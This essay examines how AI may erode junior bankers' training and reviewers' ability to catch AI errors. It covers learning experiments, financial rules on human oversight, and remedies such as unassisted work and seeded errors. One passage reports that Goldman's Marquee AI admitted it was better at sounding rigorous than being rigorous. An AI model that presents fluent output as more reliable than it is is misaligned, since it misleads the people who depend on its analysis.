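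Reconciling figures can teach something similar. A company's presentation might show less debt than its accounts do, because the presentation leaves out leases. To explain the difference, the analyst has to learn what counts as debt, and may also learn to distrust presentations.

Analysts learn from corrections too. An associate might cross a retailer off an analyst's list of comparable companies because it owns its shops while the others rent theirs. The fintech publication Tearsheet says Goldman Sachs places new hires near experienced bankers and traders so they can see why senior colleagues make particular decisions. It also notes that entry-level work has traditionally trained junior staff while producing something the bank needed.

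AI can now do a large part of junior bankers' work. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (Sisodia, 2026) reviews research and bank announcements up to October 2026. It finds that AI is most mature at retrieving documents, summarising them and drafting text, while financial analysis is improving quickly but needs stronger checks on the numbers. In *Wall Street's AI strategy could destroy its leadership pipeline* (Adams, 2026), an unnamed investment bank chief executive goes further, saying that AI could do most of an analyst's tasks faster and more accurately.

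| Traditional task | What an analyst could learn from it | What AI can change |
|---|---|---|
| Building a model | How sales, cash and debt affect one another | The analyst receives a model that already balances |
| Reconciling figures | What each figure includes, and where companies flatter themselves | AI finds the figures, and the analyst checks them |
| Writing a draft and having it corrected | How a senior banker judges relevance and comparability | AI writes the draft and can also make the corrections |

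Sisodia expects juniors to spend less time writing first versions and more time checking facts and reconciling numbers, so the second task may even grow. The third task could change without anybody noticing, because if an associate's comments go straight back into the AI, the next draft improves whether or not the analyst has understood them.

### Are banks hiring fewer juniors?

The best employment data are not specific to banks. Sisodia cites Stanford research on US payroll records, in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers after generative AI became widespread. Older workers in the same occupations fared better. Much entry-level finance work is processing information, which AI does well, but Sisodia warns against treating the 13% as a forecast for investment banking or accounting.

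Job advertisements seem to point the other way. Adams cites a PwC analysis of 2.4 million entry-level jobs in the US. The jobs most exposed to AI were seven times more likely than the least exposed to require traditionally senior skills, such as leadership. Openings for such roles grew by 35% between 2019 and 2025, while other entry-level openings fell by 10%.

The two results may be compatible, because the payroll data cover people with jobs, while PwC counted openings. An employer that asks for leadership in an entry-level job ad may hire a 28-year-old, which would add an opening to PwC's data but no worker under 26 to the payroll data. PwC's data also start more than three years before ChatGPT's release, so AI cannot explain all the growth.

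The evidence from banks themselves is more limited. Goldman had about 2,500 summer analysts in 2026, according to *Goldman Sachs' most junior bankers don't want to speak to you* (McMurray, 2026). The bank still recruits many juniors, but one year's figure doesn't show whether recruitment is rising or falling, and the bank does not offer every intern a permanent job. According to Tearsheet, Goldman's own research found that AI was hurting entry-level hiring more than senior hiring.

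Wall Street firms were also looking at how AI could let them employ fewer junior bankers for each senior one, according to a 2025 CNBC report cited in 凤凰网's *高盛合伙人警告：华尔街普及AI或削弱金融从业者思考能力* (2026). A bank could drop this plan or carry it out only in part.

Executives' public statements are more optimistic. In Axios' *AI isn't taking banking jobs, Goldman Sachs CEO says* (2025), David Solomon predicted that the work of analysts and associates would change and that AI would make capable people more productive. Three months later, he said he was not in the "job apocalypse camp" (Lichtenberg, *No 'job apocalypse'*, 2026). Adams, who coaches people who want jobs in investment banking, argues that banks should respond to higher productivity by hiring more analysts. He has an interest in that outcome, and Solomon has an interest in reassuring staff and investors.

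Hiring fewer juniors is a different problem from training them badly, and hiring data would not show how well they are trained. A bank that halves its intake might produce fewer but better experts if each analyst gets twice as much of a senior banker's time. If a bank keeps its intake but lets AI do the analysts' thinking, it could have plenty of vice presidents who cannot check a model.

### Churchman's warning

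The most widely reported warning about training came from Chris Churchman, a Goldman partner who runs Marquee, the bank's digital platform for institutional clients. On Goldman's podcast, *Exchanges*, he said he saw a danger that "we outsource our reasoning to these models, and we have cognitive atrophy" (Tilo, 2026, *Goldman Sachs partner unveils 'real danger' in working with AI*). CNBC reported the remarks from a transcript it had obtained, and other outlets repeated the story on 25 August 2026.

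Churchman gave the example of junior traders, 凤凰网 reports. They learn to judge a market by answering clients' requests for prices while an experienced trader supervises them. He said Goldman could automate this, but asked whether the bank would then still produce senior traders who understood the business. Much of what senior traders know is tacit, meaning that it isn't written down and people learn it by doing the work.

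Churchman knows this kind of training well from running currency trading at UBS. He also helps lead the AI working group in Goldman's banking and markets division, so he is not hostile to the technology. But he was predicting a danger, and he offered no measurements of what Goldman's recruits could do.

The warning became stronger as it spread. 李's article is headlined *高盛合伙人：少用AI，会“变蠢”* ("Goldman partner: use less AI, it will make you 'stupid'"). But Churchman was describing how he wanted to build AI. He hoped that in ten years, friends of a new Goldman recruit would be amazed at how much reasoning the recruit could handle.

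李 also reports that when testers challenged Marquee's AI hard, it replied that it was better at sounding rigorous than at being rigorous. An experienced trader may already suspect that a fluent answer is less rigorous than it sounds, but a recruit who has read few bad analyses has less to compare it with.

### Three sets of experiments on learning with AI

In randomised experiments with school pupils, programmers and members of the public, some participants practised with AI, and researchers then tested everyone without it. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment with junior bankers.

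*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) studied nearly a thousand high-school students. During mathematics practice, one group had a GPT-4 chatbot that answered whatever they asked. Another had a version that used guidance from teachers to give hints instead of full solutions. A third group had no AI.

In practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than students who had no AI, and those with the tutoring version scored 127% higher. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without AI, and students who had used the tutoring version did about as well as those who had practiced without AI. The tutoring version's hints largely prevented the harm, but the improvement in practice did not carry over to the exam.

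The experiment closest to a junior banker's situation is *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, by Shen and Tamkin (2026). They asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The assisted group averaged 50%, and the others averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, the skill an AI's supervisor needs most. The assisted group finished the tasks slightly faster, but the difference was not statistically significant.

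Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who asked it to explain concepts, or questioned it about the code it had written, averaged 65% or more, while those who left the coding or debugging to it averaged less than 40%. But only a few people followed each approach, and they chose it themselves, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or capable to begin with.

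*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. Two used problems with fractions and one used reading comprehension questions. People in the AI group could ask GPT-5 for help in a sidebar, and the researchers had given it the solution to each problem. After about ten minutes, the sidebar disappeared and everyone answered three more questions alone. They could skip a question without penalty.

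| Last three questions, without AI | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People included in the analysis | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Solved, after using AI | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Solved, never had AI | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Skipped, after using AI | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped, never had AI | 11% | 7% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who could not do fractions could reach three by copying answers. They excluded 26% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it, which left more weak participants in the AI group. In the second experiment, they screened everyone with a short test before the AI was available. The gap in correct answers was six percentage points, down from 17 in the first experiment,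 with a 95% confidence interval from roughly one to 12. The difference in skipping was no longer significant.

Skipped questions account for about half of each gap, and wrong answers account for the rest. The experiments may therefore have measured unwillingness to try as much as reduced ability. Liu and colleagues suggest that working alone feels slower and harder after getting instant answers. A banker whose bonus depends on the work has more reason to keep trying than a participant who receives $3.40 regardless of performance.

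In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mostly used the AI to get answers. These participants solved 65% of the final questions. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The few who said they had not used the AI solved 89%.

That last figure is a reason to doubt the comparison between hints and answers. People who had the AI sidebar but didn't use it did better than the group without AI, where 77% solved the questions. An unused sidebar can hardly have made them better at fractions, so they were presumably stronger from the start. The initial test showed no significant differences between the groups, but it had only three easy problems and could easily have missed a real difference. People who asked for answers may therefore have been weaker from the start. The best evidence that hints protect learning still comes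 from the school experiment, because Bastani and colleagues assigned the two kinds of chatbot at random.

### From a short experiment to years at a bank

These studies make it plausible that analysts who ask AI for finished work learn less from that piece of work. It is much less certain whether the losses add up over two or three years. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI and do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. Their participants had also learned fractions at school, so most were using an old skill. The programmers were learning something new, which is closer to never-skilling, but they had less than a day.

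A small loss could grow if later skills depend on earlier ones. An analyst who never understood why growth uses up cash will struggle to judge whether a company can repay a loan, and will learn less from hearing a senior banker discuss it. Analysts who have learned less also have more reason to rely on AI for the next task, as AccComp's accountants relied on their software.

But bank training could also repair the loss. An analyst works on many deals, a vice president may ask about the same concept until the analyst understands it, and clients ask awkward questions. An analyst who cannot explain a number in a meeting quickly finds out that their way of using AI isn't working, and may change it. People in a short experiment don't have time to discover this.

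This repair depends on contact with other people, which AI may reduce. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) surveyed software developers, who said that when they worked with AI they read less documentation, talked through fewer problems with colleagues and received less feedback on their code. They reported little or no change in how often they fixed bugs or solved hard problems independently. These are perceptions, and developers may misjudge their own independence.

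*Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) is an interview study of junior developers. In 12 of 13 accounts, AI answered basic how-to questions that used to go to senior colleagues. The developers still asked senior colleagues about business rules and overall design. This saves senior staff time and may lead to better conversations, but a basic question also lets a supervisor see what a newcomer has misunderstood. If an analyst asks AI what a covenant is and gets an answer that does not fit the loan they are working on, the vice president may never hear about it.

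AccComp and the German bank are longer-running examples of newcomers working with automation, but in both cases the software took over a whole task. An analyst who still has to explain and defend the AI's work may learn much more than those newcomers did.

### The case for learning with AI

The old apprenticeship was an inefficient way to learn. Analysts learned little about companies from aligning logos on slides, and their fiftieth table of comparable companies taught them less than their fifth. If AI builds the fiftieth, analysts lose almost no training. As with research analysts, though, the hours saved help them learn only if the bank doesn't use that time to ask for more output.

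AI can also teach. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people in which those who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT had learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help. Help written by human tutors did not lead to significantly different gains from ChatGPT's. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* found that AI mentoring could help disadvantaged students manage their own learning when the system refused to supply answers and asked about their strategy instead. A junior banker with such a tutor could ask the same question repeatedly without embarrassment, even at hours when senior colleagues would not want to answer it.

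Evidence from a workplace is also encouraging. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied customer-support agents whose AI assistant suggested replies during chats. Sisodia notes that novices gained much more than experienced agents, possibly because the assistant passed on the best agents' methods. During outages, when the assistant made no suggestions, the agents were still more productive than before they had it, so they had apparently learned something from it.

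This result is a serious objection to the idea that AI assistance always weakens learning. The agents saw each suggestion during a conversation, chose whether to use it and soon found out how the customer reacted. Junior bankers might learn the same way from suggestions about a model they are building. They would have less chance to learn if they received the finished model and discovered years later that one of its assumptions was wrong.

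Adams thinks analysts will take on senior work earlier, and PwC's data on job requirements are consistent with that. eFinancialCareers reports that junior employees and even interns are teaching senior bankers to use AI. A managing director who spends an hour learning about prompts may explain a deal in return. However, juniors don't necessarily learn to tell whether a valuation is sensible by using AI or attending client meetings at 23.

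The disagreement is partly about which skills will still matter. Churchman compared the possible loss of reasoning to the loss of older abilities, such as navigating a savannah or reciting whole books from memory. Few people mind that printing made bards unnecessary, because books preserve words reliably. If AI became that reliable at financial analysis, banks could let their employees' skills in it fade too. But as long as banks rely on people to catch AI's errors, they need some who can reason about a company without it.

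### What a trial inside a bank would have to measure

A bank could settle much of this by randomly assigning teams of new analysts to different rules for using AI. Some teams might use it freely from the first day, some only for explanations and hints, and some only after six months. The bank should assign whole teams rather than individuals, because analysts who sit together would share answers. Comparing new analysts with those hired five years ago would be much less convincing, since the bank may now recruit different kinds of people and give them different work.

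The bank would need to test the analysts before they started and again after perhaps six, 12 and 24 months. One part of the test should measure how well they work without AI, for example by asking them to build a small model from a company's accounts and explain how it would change if customers paid later. Another should measure what share of errors they catch when they can use AI, by giving them an AI-written credit memo with several known errors. The bank should also count how often they reject correct figures.

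The test would also have to separate skill from effort, because giving up explained much of the result in the short experiments. Analysts should have enough time and a good reason to do well, and the test should record which parts they leave blank. The bank should repeat a version of the test after the analysts have spent a week without AI. If the gap closes within that week, they were probably out of practice, but if it remains, never-skilling becomes much more likely.

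The bank would also want records of how analysts actually used AI and how much time senior colleagues spent with them. Otherwise it could not tell whether a group of analysts had learned less because AI did their work or because senior colleagues spent too little time with them. It would also have to track analysts who left, since a rule that drives out the weakest ones will appear to improve training.

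To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as in Liu and colleagues' first experiment, such a trial would need about 80 analysts in each group. For a difference only as large as in the second, it would need about 400. Both numbers would be higher in practice because the bank would assign whole teams rather than individuals. A bank of Goldman's size might recruit enough analysts over several years, but the AI would change in the meantime, so the last recruits would be learning with a very different system from the first.

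## What financial rules demand of human supervisors

A bank would have to run such a trial on its own initiative, because financial rules require much less. A rule can require people who oversee AI to be competent when they are appointed, to keep training afterwards, or to prove from time to time that they can still find errors. The main rules in December 2026 deal mostly with appointment and training, and hardly any clearly require supervisors to prove they can still find errors.

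### A reviewer whose catch rate halves

Suppose a bank appoints an experienced loan officer to review consumer loans that an AI has assessed. The officer reads 2,000 files a year. The AI makes a serious error in 80 of them, and the officer catches 48, or 60%. Two years later, the AI still makes 80 serious errors a year, but the officer catches only 24, or 30%.

The bank's recorded corrections have fallen by half, which could also happen if the AI had improved. If the AI made only 40 errors and the officer still caught 60% of them, the bank would also record 24 corrections. But only 16 errors would get through, compared with 56 if the officer's catch rate has halved. A manager who trusts the AI will probably assume that it has improved.

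### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, but not those used for detecting financial fraud, lending to companies, investment research or trading.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, spot anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, these articles come close to a legal definition of oversight competence. But Article 14 governs what the system allows a person to do, and Article 26 does not specify how a bank should check that a reviewer remains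 competent.

The loan officer was competent at first. Article 26 can be read as a continuing duty, which would put the bank in breach two years later, but nobody would know unless the bank had measured the catch rate for some other reason. Article 26 also requires organisations to monitor how the system operates, but banks can meet that duty by following the governance rules already in financial law.

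These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring. Even then, a system already in use is exempt until its design changes significantly. A bank that installs scoring software in November 2027 and leaves the design alone could avoid the duties for years. Banks often retrain scoring models on newer data, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether regulators count retraining as a significant change.

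One duty already applies, and it covers all AI systems. Article 4, which has applied since February 2025, originally required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". In July 2026 the EU weakened this, so organisations must now take measures to help staff develop AI literacy but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The EU explained that strict obligations did not suit every organisation and were a particular burden on smaller ones.

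The stronger version probably would not have exposed the loan officer's decline either. The act defines AI literacy as knowing enough to use AI sensibly and be aware of the harm it can do. A course on how language models invent facts would count, although it would not teach anyone how to judge whether a borrower's stated income is plausible.

### US guidance and effective challenge

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, issued guidance for US banks known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 these two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the guidance in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They also withdrew several related texts, including the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk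 Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

Both the 2011 guidance and the new guidance depend on effective challenge, which in the new text means that objective experts critically analyse a model and get it changed where necessary. They must know enough to find its weaknesses, be independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. A junior analyst might find a real flaw in a profitable scoring model and be ignored, while the model's developer would be listened to but may not want to find a flaw. The 2011 guidance asked for much the same qualities, under the names of incentives, competence and influence.

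The new guidance is weaker in other ways. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it states that regulators will not criticise a bank just for failing to follow it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year, whereas the new guidance lets the timing vary.

The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them novel and rapidly evolving, so a bank must decide through its own governance how to control a language model that drafts credit memos. The guidance also excludes software that only follows fixed rules, so AccComp's accounting program would probably not have counted as a model. The agencies plan to request information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised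 Interagency Guidance* (2026).

Effective challenge is the job of the people who examine the model, usually specialists in the second line of defence. Loan officers read individual files, so the guidance hardly covers their skill.

The guidance could still help the bank discover the problem indirectly, because it recommends outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what later happened. If this analysis showed that the AI still made about 80 errors a year, the bank could divide the officer's 24 corrections by that figure and find that the catch rate had fallen to 30%. However, the guidance does not include this calculation, and a bank that waited for loans to default would discover the problem years late. A better check would be to have a second person review a sample of files for factual errors.

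### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its AI guidelines on 7 October 2026. Unlike the American guidance, they cover generative AI and AI agents, and they apply to all financial institutions. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the parts on oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls and staff capability a year later.

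Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that MAS expects firms to make clear who is accountable for AI risks, manage those risks from development to retirement, and control the AI they get from suppliers, all in proportion to the risk. The key expectations it lists do not include testing whether individual reviewers still catch errors. If the loan officer worked in Singapore, clear accountability would at least identify the manager who should have noticed the decline.

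The November 2025 draft included some material on the reviewers themselves, covering automation bias, decision fatigue, and staff skills and training, according to Lexplosion Solutions' *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* (2026). More detail may follow for AI agents, since MAS intends to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance would be useful, according to Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026).

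### Personal responsibility in Britain

Britain relies heavily on holding named people responsible. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, regulators approve a bank's most senior managers, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. When senior managers delegate work, conduct rules require them to choose suitable people and oversee how they do it.

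A senior manager who appointed the loan officer and never checked the officer's work again would struggle to defend that. Managers therefore have a reason to measure how often officers catch errors, but they are not obliged to, and regulators may not ask about it until customers have already been harmed.

Banks must also certify at least once a year that employees in certain jobs are fit and proper, which includes being competent. These jobs include approving trading algorithms, but the requirement would not usually cover an ordinary reviewer of consumer loans. The yearly assessment would be a good time to test whether covered employees still find errors, but the bank chooses the method and may accept a good appraisal and a record of completed courses. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed removing the certification requirement from legislation so that regulators could design a less burdensome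 replacement.

### Rules for algorithmic trading

Trading rules are the most specific about what supervisors of algorithms must be able to do. An EU regulation that has applied since 2018, and which Britain carried over when it left the EU, requires firms to employ enough people who understand their algorithms and know how to monitor and test them. Firms must recruit staff with these skills or train them, and must then keep those skills up to date and evaluate them regularly.

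Risk and compliance staff need enough skill to follow up automatic alerts and enough authority to challenge the traders. The firm must also be able to cancel all of its unexecuted orders immediately, which would have helped Knight Capital limit its losses in 2012.

The requirement to evaluate staff skills regularly is the most likely to expose a decline like the loan officer's, but it applies only to trading and lets each firm decide what the evaluation covers. Replaying past market data would test whether staff notice trouble in time, but a multiple-choice quiz on the order system would not.

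These rules already applied in 2022, when Citigroup's stand-in desk failed to escalate its alerts. British regulators later fined the bank £61.6 million for weak controls. The employee on duty had just taken over, so even a recent, well-designed skills test might not have predicted the failure.

| Rule | Competence at appointment | Training afterwards | Proof that the person can still find errors |
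|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Required from December 2027 | Overseers must have the necessary training, with no schedule | No test specified |
| EU AI Act, AI literacy | No set level | Measures to support learning | No |
| US model risk guidance | Expected of those who challenge models, but not enforceable | Nothing specific | No |
| Singapore's AI guidelines | Capability requirements from October 2028 | Covered in the 2025 draft | Not among the key expectations |
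| UK certification | Required for certain jobs | Considered in the yearly assessment | Yearly assessment, by a method the firm chooses |
| EU and UK algorithmic trading | Required, or acquired through training | Continuous | Regular evaluation, by a method the firm chooses |

A bank could do the minimum these rules require and still not know that the loan officer's catch rate had halved, though a conscientious bank could discover it while complying with several of them.

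### Should regulators require tests?

One reason to leave testing to firms is that nobody has shown which test predicts how many errors a reviewer will catch in ordinary work. If regulators required a test too early, banks might train staff to pass it rather than to catch errors. Aviation has had decades to develop its checks, and Ebbatson still found weak pilots among those who had just passed a check.

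Firms also use AI in very different ways. A catch rate that is acceptable for marketing emails would be dangerous for large loans, and a small lender may have only two reviewers to test. The EU gave similar reasons when it weakened the literacy duty. Sébastien de Brouwer of the European Banking Federation, an industry group, warned that tighter European oversight of AI could raise banks' costs, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs*. He was talking about oversight in general, but mandatory tests would add to those costs. Banks might also prevent more losses by spending the money on hard blocks, as Citigroup would have.

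With a pass mark, some reviewers would pass or fail by chance. If a test contained 20 known errors and reviewers had to find at least ten, about 13% of those whose true catch rate is 60% would fail, and about 5% of those whose true rate is 30% would pass. The result is accurate enough to prompt a second test, but not to justify removing someone from a job.

The best argument for a requirement is that firms may not notice the decline themselves. AccComp's managers did not, although they had strong commercial reasons to keep their accountants competent. A bank whose corrections fall from 48 to 24 could mistake the drop for an improvement, and commercial pressure would then give it no reason to act.

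Firms also do not bear all the harm their errors cause. Citigroup's mistake briefly pushed down share prices across Europe, and when a bank wrongly refuses an applicant, the applicant is harmed by an error that may never show up in the bank's accounts. A bank that tests its reviewers carefully will have higher costs than a competitor that does not. Regulators are also particularly concerned with faults that affect many banks at once, for example when several use the same supplier's model.

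The objections are strongest against a uniform exam with a pass mark and much weaker against a duty to measure the catch rate in a few high-impact uses, such as consumer lending, and report it to the supervisor. The bank could choose the method, and the supervisor could compare results over time without deciding in advance what rate is good enough. The results would also give regulators the evidence they would need to justify stricter rules. Testing would still cost money, and banks might choose easy tests, so supervisors would have to check the tests as well as the results.

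### What supervisors have said about skill loss

In 2025 and 2026, financial supervisors talked more about whether people check AI than about whether those people are getting worse at checking it. The European Banking Authority (EBA) writes rules for banks in the EU. In May 2026 its head of digital finance, Ruta Merkeviciute, told Insurance Journal that the EBA was meeting national authorities to make sure bankers oversaw AI adequately. She said people should check AI credit assessments at several points in the process, not just at the end. Her colleague Alain Otaegui said banks needed to keep "at least some minimum level of human on the loop" in tasks such as checking customers' identities.

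More checkpoints help only if the reviewers can recognise an error. The same article also reported that Standard Chartered planned to cut more than 15% of its corporate function roles by 2030, and that HSBC was considering cutting around 20,000 jobs, on the assumption that AI would help it shrink its middle and back offices. If the cuts fall on experienced reviewers, a bank could become less able to supervise AI even though no individual has lost any skill.

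Supervisors face the same risk, since their own analysts can use AI to draft reports, clean data and write code. *Banking AI Gains Without Hollowing Workforce Capabilities*, by five master's students at the London School of Economics, compares central banks, regulators and government bodies. It found that they work hard to teach staff to use AI safely, but few appear to monitor whether existing skills are declining. The students warn that confidence can stay high while skill falls, so asking people whether they feel capable is not enough. They recommend that teams audit their skills together and track which tasks they hand to AI.

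The students explored some of their ideas with a small group of Bank of England staff, but the article does not express the Bank's view. It draws mainly on other research and includes no tests of anyone's skill, so it is evidence that monitoring is rare but does not show that central bankers have become less able.

If bank examiners lost expertise, they would find it harder to detect a similar loss at a bank. An examiner might notice that the loan officer's corrections had halved and ask to see the files. But an examiner who had long relied on AI summaries might be no better than the officer at finding the 56 errors in those files.

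## Ways to keep people able to catch AI errors

If a bank discovered that its loan officer was catching only 30% of the AI's errors, it would need a remedy that addressed the cause. Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 measures that could help people oversee AI agents. They recommend combining several because they do not believe any single one is enough.

Five approaches seem most useful for a financial firm. Staff can do some of their work without AI, or record their own answer before they see the AI's. The firm can plant known errors to measure how many its reviewers find, or give reviewers less to check. It can also rely less on their judgement by using automatic limits or a second AI. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, airports and psychology laboratories, and no published trial seems to have tested any of these approaches with bank staff over several years.

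### Regular work without AI

A reviewer who still analyses some companies from scratch should be better at noticing when an AI has misread one. The best evidence for this concerns airline pilots, whose recent manual practice predicted how steadily they flew. A bank can't use that evidence to work out how many credit files a reviewer should analyse by hand each month.

The choice of files probably matters as much as the number. Joona Ruissalo, one of the AccComp researchers, suggested to Athow that companies hold regular workshops on complex or unusual cases and build training environments without automation. The students at LSE suggest that staff compare their own work with an AI-assisted version. This would suit reviewers because they would practise both doing the task and finding faults in finished work.

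Suppose a reviewer finishes 20 files a day with AI and eight without it. Working without AI one day in ten would reduce output over ten days from 200 files to 188, or by 6%. Any mistakes the reviewer makes alone would also affect real borrowers, so the bank should run the AI on those eight files afterwards and look into any differences. This would also give the reviewer feedback on the same day.

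Staff facing a deadline may use AI on their unassisted day anyway, or save their easiest files for it. Newcomers need more than an occasional day of practice, and an AI tutor that gives hints instead of answers may be a reasonable compromise for them.

Even people who have kept their skills will miss many AI errors. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label without explanation, the tutors got the answer wrong 66% of the time, compared with 75.5% for the public.

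A firm can also rehearse an outage by switching the AI off for a morning and working without it. Esko Penttinen, Ruissalo's colleague, told Athow that companies should consider how likely a tool is to suddenly become unavailable. A rehearsal would show whether staff can still find the source documents, whether anyone remembers the manual procedure, and how many files the team can finish. If the bank needs to decide 30 urgent loans a day during an outage and the team can decide only 12, it has to train more people or promise customers less.

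AccComp might have discovered its problem in a one-morning rehearsal. But the result will be too optimistic if managers announce the rehearsal a week ahead and pick a quiet day.

### An independent first judgement

In an independent first judgement, the reviewer records an answer before seeing the AI's. This prevents the reviewer from using the AI's answer as a starting point and leaves a record of what the reviewer thought.

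Evidence is mixed on whether measures meant to force people to think help them resist bad AI advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research in which making people commit to an answer, or wait for the AI's, reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But it also cites an experiment on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, with 373 participants, in which three such measures all failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice, particularly among people who do not much enjoy effortful thinking.

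*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, gave some clinicians an AI's opinion at the start of a case and others only after they had formed their own. Those who saw it first scored 85% and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. Clinicians without AI scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better, by 8.9%. The AI alone scored 87%, so clinicians generally gained by agreeing with it. The trial suggests that forming an opinion first can reduce accuracy when the AI is good, but it provides little evidence of how well people catch the AI's mistakes.

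The doctors in the skin disease experiment also answered first, but they abandoned a correct answer about a third of the time when the AI was wrong. Writing down an answer first is therefore not enough if the same person can quietly change it afterward.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer.

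The researchers calculated how the procedure would have performed on ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on subjects such as skin cancer and fake videos. The procedure did better than showing people the AI's advice in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

When the AI was wrong, though, the procedure did about 12 points worse than people who had seen the AI's advice. Those people kept a correct answer 80% of the time when the AI wrongly disagreed, while the second person in the procedure rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. The procedure did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases, and people who received good advice often ignored it.

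Suppose two reviewers each judge 80% of loan files correctly, the AI judges 90% correctly, and all their errors are independent. For yes-or-no decisions, the procedure's accuracy is ha + h²(1 − a) + ha(1 − h), where h is each reviewer's accuracy and a is the AI's.

| First reviewer and AI | Files out of 100 | Correct after the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 72 |
| Reviewer right, AI wrong | 8 | 6.4 |
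| Reviewer wrong, AI right | 18 | 14.4 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 92.8 |

The procedure is more accurate than either the AI or a reviewer alone, but it corrects only 6.4 of the AI's ten errors because both reviewers have to be right. One reviewer working alone would get eight of those ten files right. A bank that cares most about catching AI errors could go back to the source documents whenever a reviewer and the AI disagree, instead of counting votes. In this example, it would have to investigate 26 files to find eight AI errors.

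The procedure also depends on the reviewers' skill, since it outperforms this AI alone only if they are right more than 75% of the time. But it does give them practice, because the first reviewer judges every file without help.

That practice loses the bank much of the time the AI would have saved. In the data used by Berger and colleagues, the procedure needed a second reviewer in 22% to 49% of cases. A bank might reserve it for large loans and a random sample of smaller ones, and ask its best reviewers to settle the disagreements. When the second reviewer was weak, the procedure did worse than giving the first reviewer the AI's advice.

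Staff may also resent having to record a judgement before they see the AI's answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the measures which best reduce overreliance tend to frustrate users. A frustrated reviewer can enter "approve" without thinking and consider the case only once the AI's answer appears, so the bank's records would look complete even though the reviewer had not really made a first judgement.

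### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a mistake that a firm puts into the work to see whether reviewers find it. Many airports test X-ray screeners this way, using a system called threat image projection. It adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had added a false threat. If it had, the screener inspects the bag again without the added picture.

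At many European airports, screeners who find too few of the fake threats inserted into X-ray images must take extra training and pass a test before they return to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). The fake threats also make threats seem less rare, which should help because people overlook things they hardly ever see. In an artificial baggage task cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), people were four times as likely to miss a target when only 1% of images contained one as when half did.

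Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million false threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more false threats also did better in the covert tests, with almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item for each standard deviation increase in score.

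This is good evidence that seeded errors can measure a reviewer's ability, but weaker evidence that they improve it. Screeners found more false threats over the years, but they may just have become familiar with the pictures, and the study had no comparison group that worked without false threats.

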